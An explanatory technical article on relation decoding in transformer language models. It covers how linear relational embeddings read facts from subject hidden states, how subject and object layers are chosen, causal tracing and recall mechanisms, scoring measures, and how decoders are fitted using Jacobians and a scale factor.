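# Choosing the layers from which relational facts about a subject are decoded in language models

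## Reading a fact from a hidden state

Relation decoding is an interpretability technique for reading a fact, such as which instrument a musician plays, from the vectors (lists of numbers) that a language model computes on its way to an answer. A researcher takes the model's vector for "Miles Davis", applies a simple map to it, and checks whether "trumpet" comes out. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that multiplying the vector by a matrix and adding a constant recovers the model's answer for most subjects in 48% of the relations they tried. The model computes a new vector for the name at every layer, and the result depends heavily on which one the researcher picks.

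One reason to decode facts from a hidden state is that a model can output a falsehood while the state still encodes the true answer. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model from 2021, 11,891 prompts that stated a false fact twice ("The capital city of England is Oslo") and left a third statement for the model to finish. GPT-J ranked the true answer first in 2% of cases, while a decoder applied to its hidden state at the last mention of the subject ("England") ranked it first in 54%.

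### From tokens to a prediction

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The embedding turns each token into a vector, which has 4,096 numbers in GPT-J. A stack of layers (also called blocks) then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately.

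Both parts leave the existing vector in place and add something to it:

vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

The idea of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A hidden state is this vector at one position after one layer. Each layer only adds to the vector, so hidden states have the same number of entries at every depth, and a researcher can run the same fitting procedure on any of them.

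The output head, which follows the last layer, is a matrix with one row for each token in the model's vocabulary. The model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by this matrix to get one score per token. The token with the highest score is the model's top prediction for the next token.

### Where the subject and the object sit

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). To get the fact out of a model, they turn the subject and relation into a prompt, "Miles Davis plays the", and let the model continue. If each of the four words is one token, GPT-J computes 112 hidden states for this prompt, one per token at each of its 28 layers, and a relation decoder uses two of them.

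| | Miles | Davis | plays | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the last layer | | | | object state |
| After a chosen earlier layer | | subject state | | |
| Embedding | | | | |

The subject state is the residual-stream vector at "Davis", the last token of the subject, after a given layer, called the subject layer. The object state is the vector that the decoder should reproduce, and the layer after which it is taken is called the object layer. In the standard set-up, the object state is the vector at "the" after the final layer, because the output head produces "trumpet" from that vector.

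Some studies take the object state from elsewhere. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, append the answer to the prompt and average the hidden states of the answer's tokens at a layer just before the last.

The subject is read at its last token because attention in these models gives each position information only from itself and earlier positions. The model has no way to tell Miles Davis from any other Miles until "Davis", where it has the full name. Earlier studies of factual recall also found that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers add facts about the subject at this last token, a process known as enrichment. Hernandez and colleagues cite those studies for their choice. The same rule applies to a single word split into several tokens. In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu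 (2023) give the example of "Berlin", which splits into "Ber" and "lin", and they read it at "lin".

The rule of reading only the subject's last token can fail when several entities share a surname. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) examines what OLMo-3-7B, an open model from 2025, associates with the name Rolf Thommessen, whom the dataset lists as an actor. The top token was "whistlebl", probably because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on digital whistleblowing. The first name apparently did little to identify the person. Lu and colleagues average over all the subject's tokens, but they do not test whether this helps with ambiguous names.

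Because attention only looks backward, the state at "Davis" is the same whether the prompt continues with "plays the" or "was born in". The subject state can therefore reflect which fact the researcher is about to ask for only if text before the name indicates it. Hernandez and colleagues put seven solved examples of the same relation ahead of the subject when they fit a decoder, and one of their templates, "The capital of {} is", mentions the relation before the country.

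### What a layer number means

Papers report the layer they chose as a number, such as "layer 14", which is easy to misread. Chanin and colleagues count from 0, so they call the last of Llama2-7b's 32 layers layer 31, while someone counting from 1 would call it layer 32. Lu and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face library stores the embedding as item 0 in its list of hidden states, so the state after block 14, counting from 0, is item 15. "At layer 14" can also mean either the vector that goes into the layer or the one that comes out.

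An error of one layer may change little in the middle of a deep network, but at the bottom it can mean confusing the embedding, which holds only the token itself, with a state that has already passed through attention. Hernandez and colleagues write "emb" instead of a layer number for the two relations that were best read from GPT-J's embedding.

Models also differ in depth. Layer 26, as Lu and colleagues number them, is the second-to-last layer in a 28-layer model, while in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) the 26th layer is the final one.

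Expressing a layer's position as a share of the whole stack makes it easier to compare models with different numbers of layers. Chanin and colleagues take the subject state at layer 14 in GPT-J and layer 17 in Llama2-7b. If they count both models from 0, these are the 15th of 28 layers and the 18th of 32, or 54% and 56% of the way up. In contrast, layer 20, also counted from 0, is 75% of the way up GPT-J but 66% of the way up Llama2-7b. Lu and colleagues choose the layer by relative depth, reading the subject at half the number of layers, rounded down, which is layer 14 in their 28-layer models and layer 16 in their 32-layer ones. Two models can still do the same work at different relative depths, so equal percentages are a starting point for comparison and do not show that the layers play the same role.

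### Three scores

A relation decoder is any map that a researcher fits to turn subject states into the objects of one relation. Each relation needs its own decoder, so the one that gives the instrument for Miles Davis also works for other musicians, but capitals need a separate one. The most common kind is the linear relational embedding (LRE), which multiplies the subject state by a matrix and adds a constant vector. With any relation decoder, the researcher passes the output through the model's own output head and checks which token scores highest.

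Faithfulness is the share of test subjects for which this token equals the model's own top token. Write s for the subject state, o for the object state, R for the decoder and D for the output head. The decoder succeeds on a subject when

top token of D(R(s)) = top token of D(o)

On OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 87.5% for a decoder of countries' capitals and 7.5% for a decoder of people's fathers.

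Accuracy compares the decoder's output with the first token of the dataset's answer, while faithfulness compares it with the model's own output. These targets differ whenever the model is wrong. For example, Lu and colleagues asked a model which company developed the iISO flash shoe, a camera fitting, and it answered "Nike" instead of the company in the dataset. A decoder that produced "Nike" from the subject state would be faithful but inaccurate, because it would match the model's answer and not the dataset's. Faithfulness is the better measure for understanding the model's computation, and accuracy is better for extracting true facts from the model.

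The literature uses "faithfulness" both for accuracy against the ground truth and for agreement with the model's top prediction. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, use the first definition, while Rohweder and colleagues state that they use the second. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) also scores against the dataset's answer but calls the measure Hits@1. The two measures are the same if a study keeps only the items that the model gets right, as Hernandez and colleagues do, because the model's top token is then the first token of the true object.

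Both scores depend only on the first token, so they can overstate a decoder's accuracy. Rohweder and colleagues found that in the relation linking people to their universities, OLMo-3-7B's top token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A decoder that returned "University" for every name would therefore reach 59% faithfulness without identifying any institution. Parents' names have a similar problem because many share a first name. Hernandez and colleagues count 962 different mothers in their data but only 380 different first tokens under GPT-J's tokenizer.

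Causality, the third score, measures whether the decoder can be used to steer the model. Hernandez and colleagues take the object state for another subject, for example Cat Stevens, for whom the model predicts "guitar". They run the decoder backwards to find what change in the subject state would turn the trumpet's object state into the guitar's. Then they add that change to the state at "Davis" and let the remaining layers run. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the top prediction, and causality is the share of edits that succeed. In one example, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet in his band" before the edit and "guitar live with his band" after it. Chanin and colleagues use a less strict criterion, counting an edit as successful if the new object becomes more probable than the old one. They also edit the subject at all layers at once, so the two papers' causality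 figures are not directly comparable.

### The 47 relations

Most of the later work reuses a dataset of 47 relations in four categories, in which each relation has a list of subject–object pairs and prompt templates. Hernandez and colleagues, who assembled it, took the factual relations from Wikidata and CounterFact, an earlier collection, and wrote the others themselves. The bias relations record stereotypes that a model may have learned, such as the gender it associates with doctors.

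| Category | Example | Relations | Pairs | Pairs GPT-J answers correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | The Space Needle → Seattle | 26 | 9,696 | 4,652 |
| Commonsense | banana → yellow | 8 | 374 | 219 |
| Linguistic | bad → worst | 6 | 806 | 507 |
| Bias | doctor → man | 7 | 213 | 96 |

That makes 11,089 pairs, and about half remain after excluding those the model answers incorrectly. These are excluded because the subject state may not contain a fact that the model gets wrong. As a result, each model has a different test set. Of the 994 pairs of people and their mothers, GPT-J answers about 183 correctly, and LLaMA-13B, a larger model from 2023, about 614. A decoder's scores on the two models are therefore based on different sets of people, and GPT-J's set may lean towards those whose mothers are well known.

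Later studies select from the 47 relations in ways that change the average. Chanin and colleagues drop the relations in which every object belongs to a single subject, which leaves 39. Christ and colleagues keep all 47 and build an extended set of 79. Lu and colleagues report on 28 relations. They require more than ten held-out pairs, which rules out every relation about countries' capitals, currencies and languages. Rohweder and colleagues report on a different 28. They require subjects with proper names, which keeps those relations but excludes verbs and adjectives. They also score every pair, including those the model gets wrong. Average faithfulness is therefore hard to compare across these papers, even apart from any difference in layers.

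Decoding a relation from a new model requires choosing a subject layer and an object layer, fitting a decoder on some of the subjects, scoring it on others, and judging whether the score is reliable. Reliability is hard to judge when a relation has few examples. The dataset has only 24 countries with their capitals. Fitting the decoder on eight of them leaves 16 for testing, so a single country changes the score by about six percentage points.

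## How a subject's hidden state changes with depth

The choice of subject layer determines how much of the information the model adds at "Davis" reaches the decoder. If the layer is too low, the hidden state may contain the name but not the facts associated with it. If it is too high, the model may already have copied those facts to the end of the prompt.

Saying that a fact "is at layer 14" can mean three things. It can mean that the subject's hidden state at that layer contains the fact, so that some method, however complicated, could recover it. It can mean that a linear map can decode the fact from that state, which is a stronger claim because a matrix and a constant can compute far less than the rest of a language model can. Or it can mean that the model uses that state to produce its answer, so that changing the state changes the answer.

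A subject's hidden state can determine an answer without containing it in readable form. A state that only identifies France already determines the answer "Paris" for anything that can look up capitals, and the model's later layers may do that lookup. In layers near the top of the model, the state may still hold "Paris" in readable form when the model no longer takes its answer from that state.

### From a name to an answer

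The standard account of factual recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. In their account, recall has three steps:

1. Feed-forward parts in the early and middle layers enrich the subject's last token with attributes of the subject.
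2. Information about the relation reaches the final position, which is the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention at the final position extracts the requested attribute from the subject's state.

Experiments that block attention provide the evidence for the order of the last two steps. Only attention moves information between positions, so Geva and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to the subject's tokens and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They did this for nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, the block cut the probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop at earlier layers.

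Part of the 60% drop is unrelated to facts, because both models depend heavily on the first token in the text, and in many prompts that token belongs to the subject. When Geva and colleagues left attention to the first token open, the largest drop was 40%, but the order of the two peaks stayed the same. In GPT-2 XL, they also blocked attention to all but one of the subject's tokens. The prediction was usually preserved when the subject's last token was left open, but typically lost 50% to 100% of its probability when a different one was. This supports reading the subject's hidden state at its last token.

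To measure enrichment, they passed hidden states from every layer through the output head and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. The attributes rate is the share of these tokens that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. At the subject's last token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, far above the rate at other positions. The average of the subject's token embeddings had a rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, GPT-J's top tokens at layer 13 included "ice", "ring" and "career". By layer 17, "hockey" and "NHL" ranked highest.

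Most of this enrichment came from the feed-forward parts. Geva and colleagues set the output of these parts to zero at the subject's last token for ten layers in a row. When these were early layers, the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL fell by about 88% on average. Zeroing the output of the attention parts instead lowered it by less than 30%.

The attributes rate is a loose measure because it counts related words rather than correct facts. GPT-2 XL's top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The output head also decodes early layers poorly, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the rise with depth may come from the measure itself. They doubt that this explains the whole trend, since the rate was low at the embedding and still rose in the last few layers, where the output head works better.

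Geva and colleagues tested the extraction step by passing each attention update at the final position through the output head and checking whether its top token was the model's eventual answer. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J, compared with 31.3% and 41% for the feed-forward parts. Extraction depended on enrichment. When they gave the attention parts an early-layer version of the subject's states, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

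When Geva and colleagues passed the subject's state through the output head at the layers where extraction happened, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average out of some 50,000 tokens, so the attention sublayers did more than copy the top-ranked token. An enriched state holds many attributes at once, and if the question comes after the name, the state cannot reflect which one is requested. The model has to select the attribute, and so does a relation decoder. Hernandez and colleagues found low faithfulness when they skipped this selection, either by reading the subject state directly through the output head or by adding a constant to it without multiplying by a matrix.

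### Restoring one state at a time

A year earlier, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had found the importance of the subject's last token by another route, which they call causal tracing. It runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, and the model usually loses the answer.
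3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher overwrites one hidden state with its value from the clean run and lets the remaining layers continue.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored state carried information that the answer depends on. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows where such states are.

On 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knows, the average probability of the correct token was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. Restoring the state at the subject's last token raised it to 15.0% at the best layer, around layer 15 of 48. A second peak appeared at the final position in the last layers, as expected, since the model predicts from there. The pattern was similar in GPT-J and in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, but the depth of the peak varied between models.

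The most effective layer also varied between facts. When Meng and colleagues chose the most effective layer for each fact, the average recovery was 19.5% instead of 15.0%. Some of that difference is due to chance, since the highest of 48 noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate. The rest suggests that no single layer is best for every fact, even within one model.

A strong tracing effect at an early layer does not show that the fact is already there. Meng and colleagues repeated the restoration while keeping the subject token's feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. The low-layer states had restored "Seattle" because later feed-forward modules could process them. Those states may have encoded the Space Needle's identity but not its location. The depth at which a state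 stops needing this processing is therefore a better guide to which layer to read than the depth at which tracing first shows an effect.

In some prompts, the subject's last token was not decisive. For "Windows Media Player", the information about the manufacturer came from "Windows", and "Electric" did not matter for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric. A decoder that reads the last token could miss such facts at every layer.

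### Tracing and the choice of layer

Meng and colleagues also used tracing to decide where to edit a model. Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), changes feed-forward weights in one layer so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. They chose layer 6 as the default for GPT-J based on average tracing results.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts with a strong tracing effect there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this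 to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the layers 4–9 that editing methods have used successfully.

One reason for the weak correlation may be that ROME rarely failed. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little failure for tracing to predict. However, they also tried three other editing methods and several other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. The result also held in GPT-2 XL and when they traced only the subject's last token.

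They interpret this to mean that the two methods measure different things. Tracing shows where hidden states carry information about a fact, and editing success shows where a change to the weights can override it. Reading a fact is closer to tracing than to editing, so tracing may still help in choosing a subject layer. But that needs its own test, because tracing also seemed a plausible guide to editing until researchers checked it fact by fact.

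Another reason not to take the reading layer straight from a trace is that a restored run passes the restored state through all the remaining layers, which are highly nonlinear, while a linear decoder has only one matrix. Restoring a state can therefore recover the answer even when a linear decoder cannot read it from that state. Tracing can suggest a range of layers, but finding which ones work requires fitting and scoring decoders within that range.

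### Facts that attention supplies at the answer position

Attention can sometimes supply the answer itself, although the three-step account suggests that the answer is already in the subject's state before attention extracts it. An attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the states it reads by its own matrix, which can store facts, and adds the result to the final position. Geva and colleagues looked for heads whose matrix directly maps a token of the subject to the answer, for example "iPod" to "Apple". They found such a head in 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

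If such a head retrieves the fact, the subject's state only has to identify the iPod, and "Apple" first appears at the final position. The subject's state then doesn't contain the fact at any layer. A linear decoder may still succeed because, for fixed attention weights, the head's contribution is a matrix times the subject's state (ignoring the rescaling that comes before it). An LRE estimated from the model's derivatives includes that matrix. Faithfulness can therefore be high either because the state contains the fact or because the decoder includes a lookup that the model performs later.

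The heads may also be less selective than the word "extraction" suggests. *InversionView* (2024) examined 25 heads and found that they tended to move the subject's most important attribute, whether or not the prompt asked for it. Geva and colleagues measured the combined output of all the heads in a layer, so the requested attribute could rank highest in that sum even if no single head had selected it.

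*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) likewise explains recall as a sum of contributions at the final position, from heads that respond to the subject, to the relation or to both. For "Miles Davis plays the", one set of heads might promote words connected with Davis and another might promote instruments, and "trumpet" would score highest because both sets promote it. The relation heads contribute roughly the same thing for every musician, so a decoder can include their contribution in its constant term. Only the part that differs between musicians has to come from the subject's state.

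No subject layer works when the final position computes the answer from several inputs in a way that no matrix can approximate. Facts that change over time come close to this case. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied four open-weight models on prompts where the correct object depends on a specified date. The date affects the answer by two routes. In the first, it changes the subject's state, which then represents the subject as of that year. In the second, the final position reads the date directly, and feed-forward layers there use it to favor the correct object. For most prompts, the models used both routes, and the effects added up. A decoder that reads only the subject's state would miss the direct route's contribution.

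These failures all look alike because the model answers correctly while the decoder fails at every layer. Hernandez and colleagues saw this with the relation between companies and their CEOs. They suggest that the model computes the answer nonlinearly, but low faithfulness alone does not show whether the fact is missing from the hidden state or present in a form that a linear decoder cannot extract.

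A researcher in this position can look at the attention heads instead. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on models' internal vectors. The range of answers that a relation allows predicted both how well the probes worked and how concentrated the features specific to that relation were in individual heads.

### Why enrichment can make a fact linearly readable

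Enrichment appears to make facts about the subject easier to recover with a linear decoder, as well as helping the model's own later layers. Hernandez and colleagues estimated LREs from the subject's embedding and from a higher layer chosen for each relation. The LREs estimated from the embedding were less faithful in all four categories of relation.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* offers a theory of what such a readable state might look like. In its simplest construction, a model stores R relations for N subjects by dividing each subject's vector into R blocks, each of which encodes one attribute, such as birthplace or occupation. A vector of 6R log(N) + 1 numbers is enough, so its length grows only slowly with the number of subjects. The feed-forward part stores no facts and only selects the block for the relation in the prompt. A linear decoder for such a vector is easy to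 build, because a matrix that copies one block and discards the others recovers the attribute exactly.

When Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models on artificial facts, the subject vectors resembled sums of attribute codes. The trained feed-forward part worked on a new set of facts without retraining, once the subject vectors had been replaced to match. This differs from the usual view that feed-forward parts store the facts, but the two views may describe different depths of a real model. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that in real models the additive structure might emerge only at intermediate layers, particularly for names of several tokens. In that case, early feed-forward parts could still supply the facts, and the readable sum would form only afterwards.

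### Enrichment in newer models

Experiments on models from 2024 and 2025 confirm that the subject's state matters but make enrichment look less orderly. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked how much processing a subject needs in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They copied the subject's state from one layer into all higher layers, so that the subject received no further processing, and looked for the lowest layer at which the model still answered correctly. For most facts, this layer was in the early-to-middle part of the stack.

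They then tested which of the layers below that point were necessary. In their example, the prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and the model should answer "German". They send Merkel's embedding straight into layer 4 and the output of layer 4 straight into layer 8. At the layers in between, they insert the states of Bill Gates, for whom the answer would be "English". If the model still answers "German", the skipped layers are not needed. Most facts required several layers, often with gaps between them. For most facts, at least one other set of layers also worked, but it was longer and reached deeper into the model.

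A fact usually doesn't appear in the hidden state at a single layer. Some facts are complete earlier than others, so a decoder fitted at a low layer may be given finished states for some subjects and unfinished ones for others. A somewhat higher layer would avoid this problem. The experiment has the same limit as causal tracing, though, because the rest of the model remains in place. A state can pass the test by identifying Merkel clearly enough for a later attention head to supply "German".

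Hochman and colleagues also offer an explanation for the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. If a subject has to pass through several transformations, an edit can succeed by disrupting any one of them, wherever the fact is stored.

Feed-forward and attention parts may not play the same roles in every model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early feed-forward parts are important in GPT-type models, but found that factual associations in Qwen-based models are concentrated more in attention. If much of that attention acts at the final position, fewer facts would be present in the subject's state. Hochman and colleagues' results for Qwen3 8B suggest that the subject's state still becomes sufficient fairly early for most facts. Even so, the subject layer that works in GPT-J is weak evidence about which layer will work in a Qwen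 model.

The account also assumes that the model processes text from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in masked words using text on both sides. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the first attention sublayer in such a model mixes the wording of the relation into the subject's state. Letting the subject's tokens attend only to that wording preserved 84% of the effect of full attention in that layer. The subject's state therefore depends on the question even when the question comes after the name.

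### When the model stops using the subject's state

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tests how far up the layers a model still relies on the subject's state, which the findings above do not show. It swaps states between prompts in four models with three to eight billion parameters. For example, it replaces the state at "France" in a prompt about the capital of France with the state at "Japan" from a matching prompt, then checks whether the model answers "Tokyo". The swap worked in 90% to 100% of cases in early and middle layers, but in only 2% to 4% in late layers. Swapping the state at the final position gave the opposite pattern, with about 2.4% success in the lower layers and 88% to 97% in the late ones.

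Agarwal also swapped final-position states between prompts with the same subject but different relations. The relation began to determine the answer 10 to 16 layers before the subject did. Geva and colleagues had found the same order by blocking attention.

| Model | Number of layers | Relation controls the final position from | Subject controls the final position from | Swapping the subject's state stops working around |
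|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | layer 6 | layer 18 | layers 18–20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | layer 10 | layer 20 | layers 20–22 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | layer 16 | layer 32 | layer 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | layer 14 | layer 24 | layers 24–26 |

These layer numbers are approximate, because Agarwal tested every other layer and used short fill-in-the-blank prompts. They also depend on the success-rate threshold for counting control as established, which is 40% in the table. With thresholds from 20% to 50%, the gap between relation and subject ranged from 4 to 20 layers, but the relation always came first.

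Swapping one country for another in an early layer would change the answer even if the state at "Japan" held only the country's identity, because the later layers would enrich the new country instead. The success of early swaps therefore doesn't show that the state already contains "Tokyo". The failure of late swaps is more informative for choosing a subject layer. Above the switch, the state at "Japan" may still contain "Tokyo", and a linear decoder may still read it there, but the model has already moved what it needs to the final position. A faithful decoder at that depth shows what information remains in the state, but not how the model reaches its answer.

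Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B also stop relying on the subject's state at different relative depths. Llama-3-8B has stopped by layer 24, while Qwen2.5-3B still relies on it at layer 27, though each layer is three quarters of the way through its model.

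## Fitting a decoder between two layers

After choosing the subject and object layers, a researcher still has to find the LRE's matrix and constant. The model's layers between the two states transform the subject state into the object state nonlinearly, and the LRE approximates this transformation with a linear map.

### Approximating the layers by their slope

Write F for everything the model computes between the subject state s and the object state, with the rest of the prompt held fixed. If s and F(s) were single numbers, the best straight line near a point s₀ would be the tangent at that point:

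F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + F′(s₀)(s − s₀)

This is a first-order Taylor expansion. Because a hidden state in GPT-J has 4,096 numbers, the slope F′ becomes a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the Jacobian J. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the object state changes with one number in the subject state. Collecting the terms that do not depend on s gives

F(s) ≈ Js + (F(s₀) − Js₀)

which has the form of an LRE.

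A tangent is only accurate near the point where it touches the curve, and the state for another musician may lie far from s₀. Hernandez and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation for n = 8 reference subjects and average the results:

W = mean of Jᵢ

b = mean of (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ)

decoder: R(s) = βWs + b

The scale factor β is a single number, usually above 1. Averaging works if F is one linear map plus a constant and an error term, and both the error and its slope average to zero over the relation's subjects.

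For one pair of layers, the procedure is:

1. Pick eight subject–object pairs that the model completes correctly.
2. For each pair, write a prompt that ends with the subject and the relation, and put the other seven pairs in front as solved examples.
3. Run the model and save the subject state and the object state.
4. Compute the Jacobian of the object state with respect to the subject state.
5. Average over the eight pairs to get W and b.
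6. For a new subject, compute βWs + b and pass the result through the output head.

Step 4 takes the most computation. A Jacobian for GPT-J has about 16.8 million entries, and computing all of them takes 4,096 passes through the model for each reference subject. The decoder only needs the product of a Jacobian with a vector, so Rohweder and colleagues compute that product directly by differentiating twice, which takes a small fixed number of passes. However, the fastest implementations of attention do not support second derivatives, so this method requires a slower one.

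Hernandez and colleagues used eight pairs because that was the most they could fit on one graphics card with GPT-J. For most relations, scores levelled off after about five pairs.

### What the solved examples do

A model could reasonably continue "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", "blues" or "role". Putting seven lines about other musicians and their instruments before it makes the instrument much more likely. This matters for the fit because the Jacobian J describes how the model's actual output responds to the subject, so if the model were about to write "blues", J would describe a different relation.

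The solved examples matter less once the decoder has been fitted. Hernandez and colleagues fitted decoders with solved examples, then applied them to subject states from prompts that contained only the subject's name, and faithfulness was similar. The wording of the relation also made little difference. Faithfulness stayed between 0.84 and 0.87 across four templates for capitals, and between 0.41 and 0.46 across three for occupations.

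Solved examples also keep the subject away from the start of the text, where hidden states can be abnormally large. For part of their work, Rohweder and colleagues used a prompt that has no examples and begins with the subject's name. In four of their seven models, they had to put a line break before the name to make the states smaller.

### Why the slope comes out too small

A one-dimensional example shows how an average of correct slopes can be far too low. Let F(s) = tanh(2s), an S-shaped curve that is steep around zero and flat on both sides. Suppose that trumpeters sit at s = 1 and guitarists at s = −1, and that a positive output means "trumpet" and a negative one "guitar". With one reference subject at each point:

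- The slope of F is 0.14 at both points, so W = 0.14.
- The outputs are 0.96 and −0.96, so the slope of the line between the two points is 0.96.

The average slope understates the real change by a factor of almost seven. Both references are on flat parts of the curve, where a small change in s hardly affects the output, so neither slope reflects the steep section between the two references. The errors in the two slopes have the same sign, so the assumption that they average to zero is wrong.

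In this balanced case b is zero, and the decoder still gets the sign right. But if the references are two trumpeters and one guitarist, b = 0.27, and for a guitarist the decoder returns −0.14 + 0.27 = 0.13, which means "trumpet". The constant b is positive because most of the references are trumpeters, and the subject's own contribution is too small to offset it. Multiplying that contribution by β = 2.25 changes the output to −0.32 + 0.27 = −0.05, which correctly means "guitar".

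Rohweder and colleagues describe the same problem in real models. Without scaling, the constant dominates and the decoder returns much the same object for every subject.

Hernandez and colleagues attribute the understated slope to layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size before it enters an attention or feed-forward part. If the subject state doubles in length, those parts receive the same input as before. The derivative can therefore give the right direction for a change but the wrong size. Saturation, as in the tanh example, may also contribute, since the model's answers for the reference subjects are already settled.

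To measure the shortfall, they took pairs of subjects and compared the actual change in the object state from one subject to the other with the change that W predicts in the same direction.

| Relation | Actual change divided by predicted change |
|---|---|
| Athlete → sport | 2.5 |
| Object → category | 3.1 |
| Country → capital | 4.2 |
| First name → likely birthplace | 4.3 |

Scaling W up by a factor β improves the decoder considerably. In GPT-J, faithfulness averaged over all relations was 0.43 at β = 1 and 0.59 at β = 2.25, the value that Hernandez and colleagues adopted for the whole model. It fell to 0.52 at β = 5. At β = 0, only the constant is left and the decoder gives every subject the same answer, but faithfulness was still 0.17.

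The adopted value of β is below all four measured ratios. One likely reason is that faithfulness depends only on which token ranks first. β has to make the subject's contribution outweigh the constant, which can take a smaller β than restoring the change to its full size.

Values of β from different papers are not always interchangeable. Rohweder and colleagues also include β in the constant, so their decoder is the mean of F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ), and β scales only the difference between the new subject and the references. The original form also adds the same vector, (β − 1) times the mean of Jᵢsᵢ, to every subject's output. This vector can change the top token.

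### What the constant contributes

Rohweder and colleagues tested what each term of a decoder does, using OLMo-3-7B at layer 17 with β = 3. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia and Brazil. The decoder for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 of the 22. When they kept its constant but replaced its matrix with the one fitted for largest cities, it still gave the correct capital for 12. The constant alone gave no correct capitals.

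For this pair of relations, the constant largely determines whether the decoder outputs the capital or the largest city, and the matrix supplies information about the country. The two matrices are not fully interchangeable. In the reverse test, the decoder for largest cities fell from 12 correct answers to 8 when it used the matrix for capitals. The decoder for capitals fell from 12 to 6 when it used a matrix fitted on a prompt about currencies.

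The constant was also fairly insensitive to the choice of references. Rohweder and colleagues recomputed it 500 times from random sets of eight other countries, leaving the matrix term unchanged, and the number of correct capitals stayed between 10 and 14.

### Other ways to fit

An LRE takes its matrix from the model's derivatives. The alternatives either learn a map from pairs of states or do without a matrix.

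| Method | Decoder | What it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRE | βWs + b | About eight correct pairs, derivatives, a value for β | F is close to linear across the relation's subjects |
| Linear regression | Ws + b | Subject and object states, ideally for many pairs | The training pairs cover the ways in which new subjects differ |
| Translation | s + b | Subject and object states for a few pairs | The same shift leads from subject to object every time |
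| Direct decoding (logit lens) | s | Only the output head | The object is already the top token in the subject state |
| KL-divergence probe | One linear score per allowed answer | Thousands of texts, the model's answer probabilities, a short list of answers | The log-odds between answers are linear in the state |

Hernandez and colleagues compared the LRE with the next three methods on GPT-J, giving the same number of examples to each method that needed them. The LRE was the most faithful in all four categories of relation.

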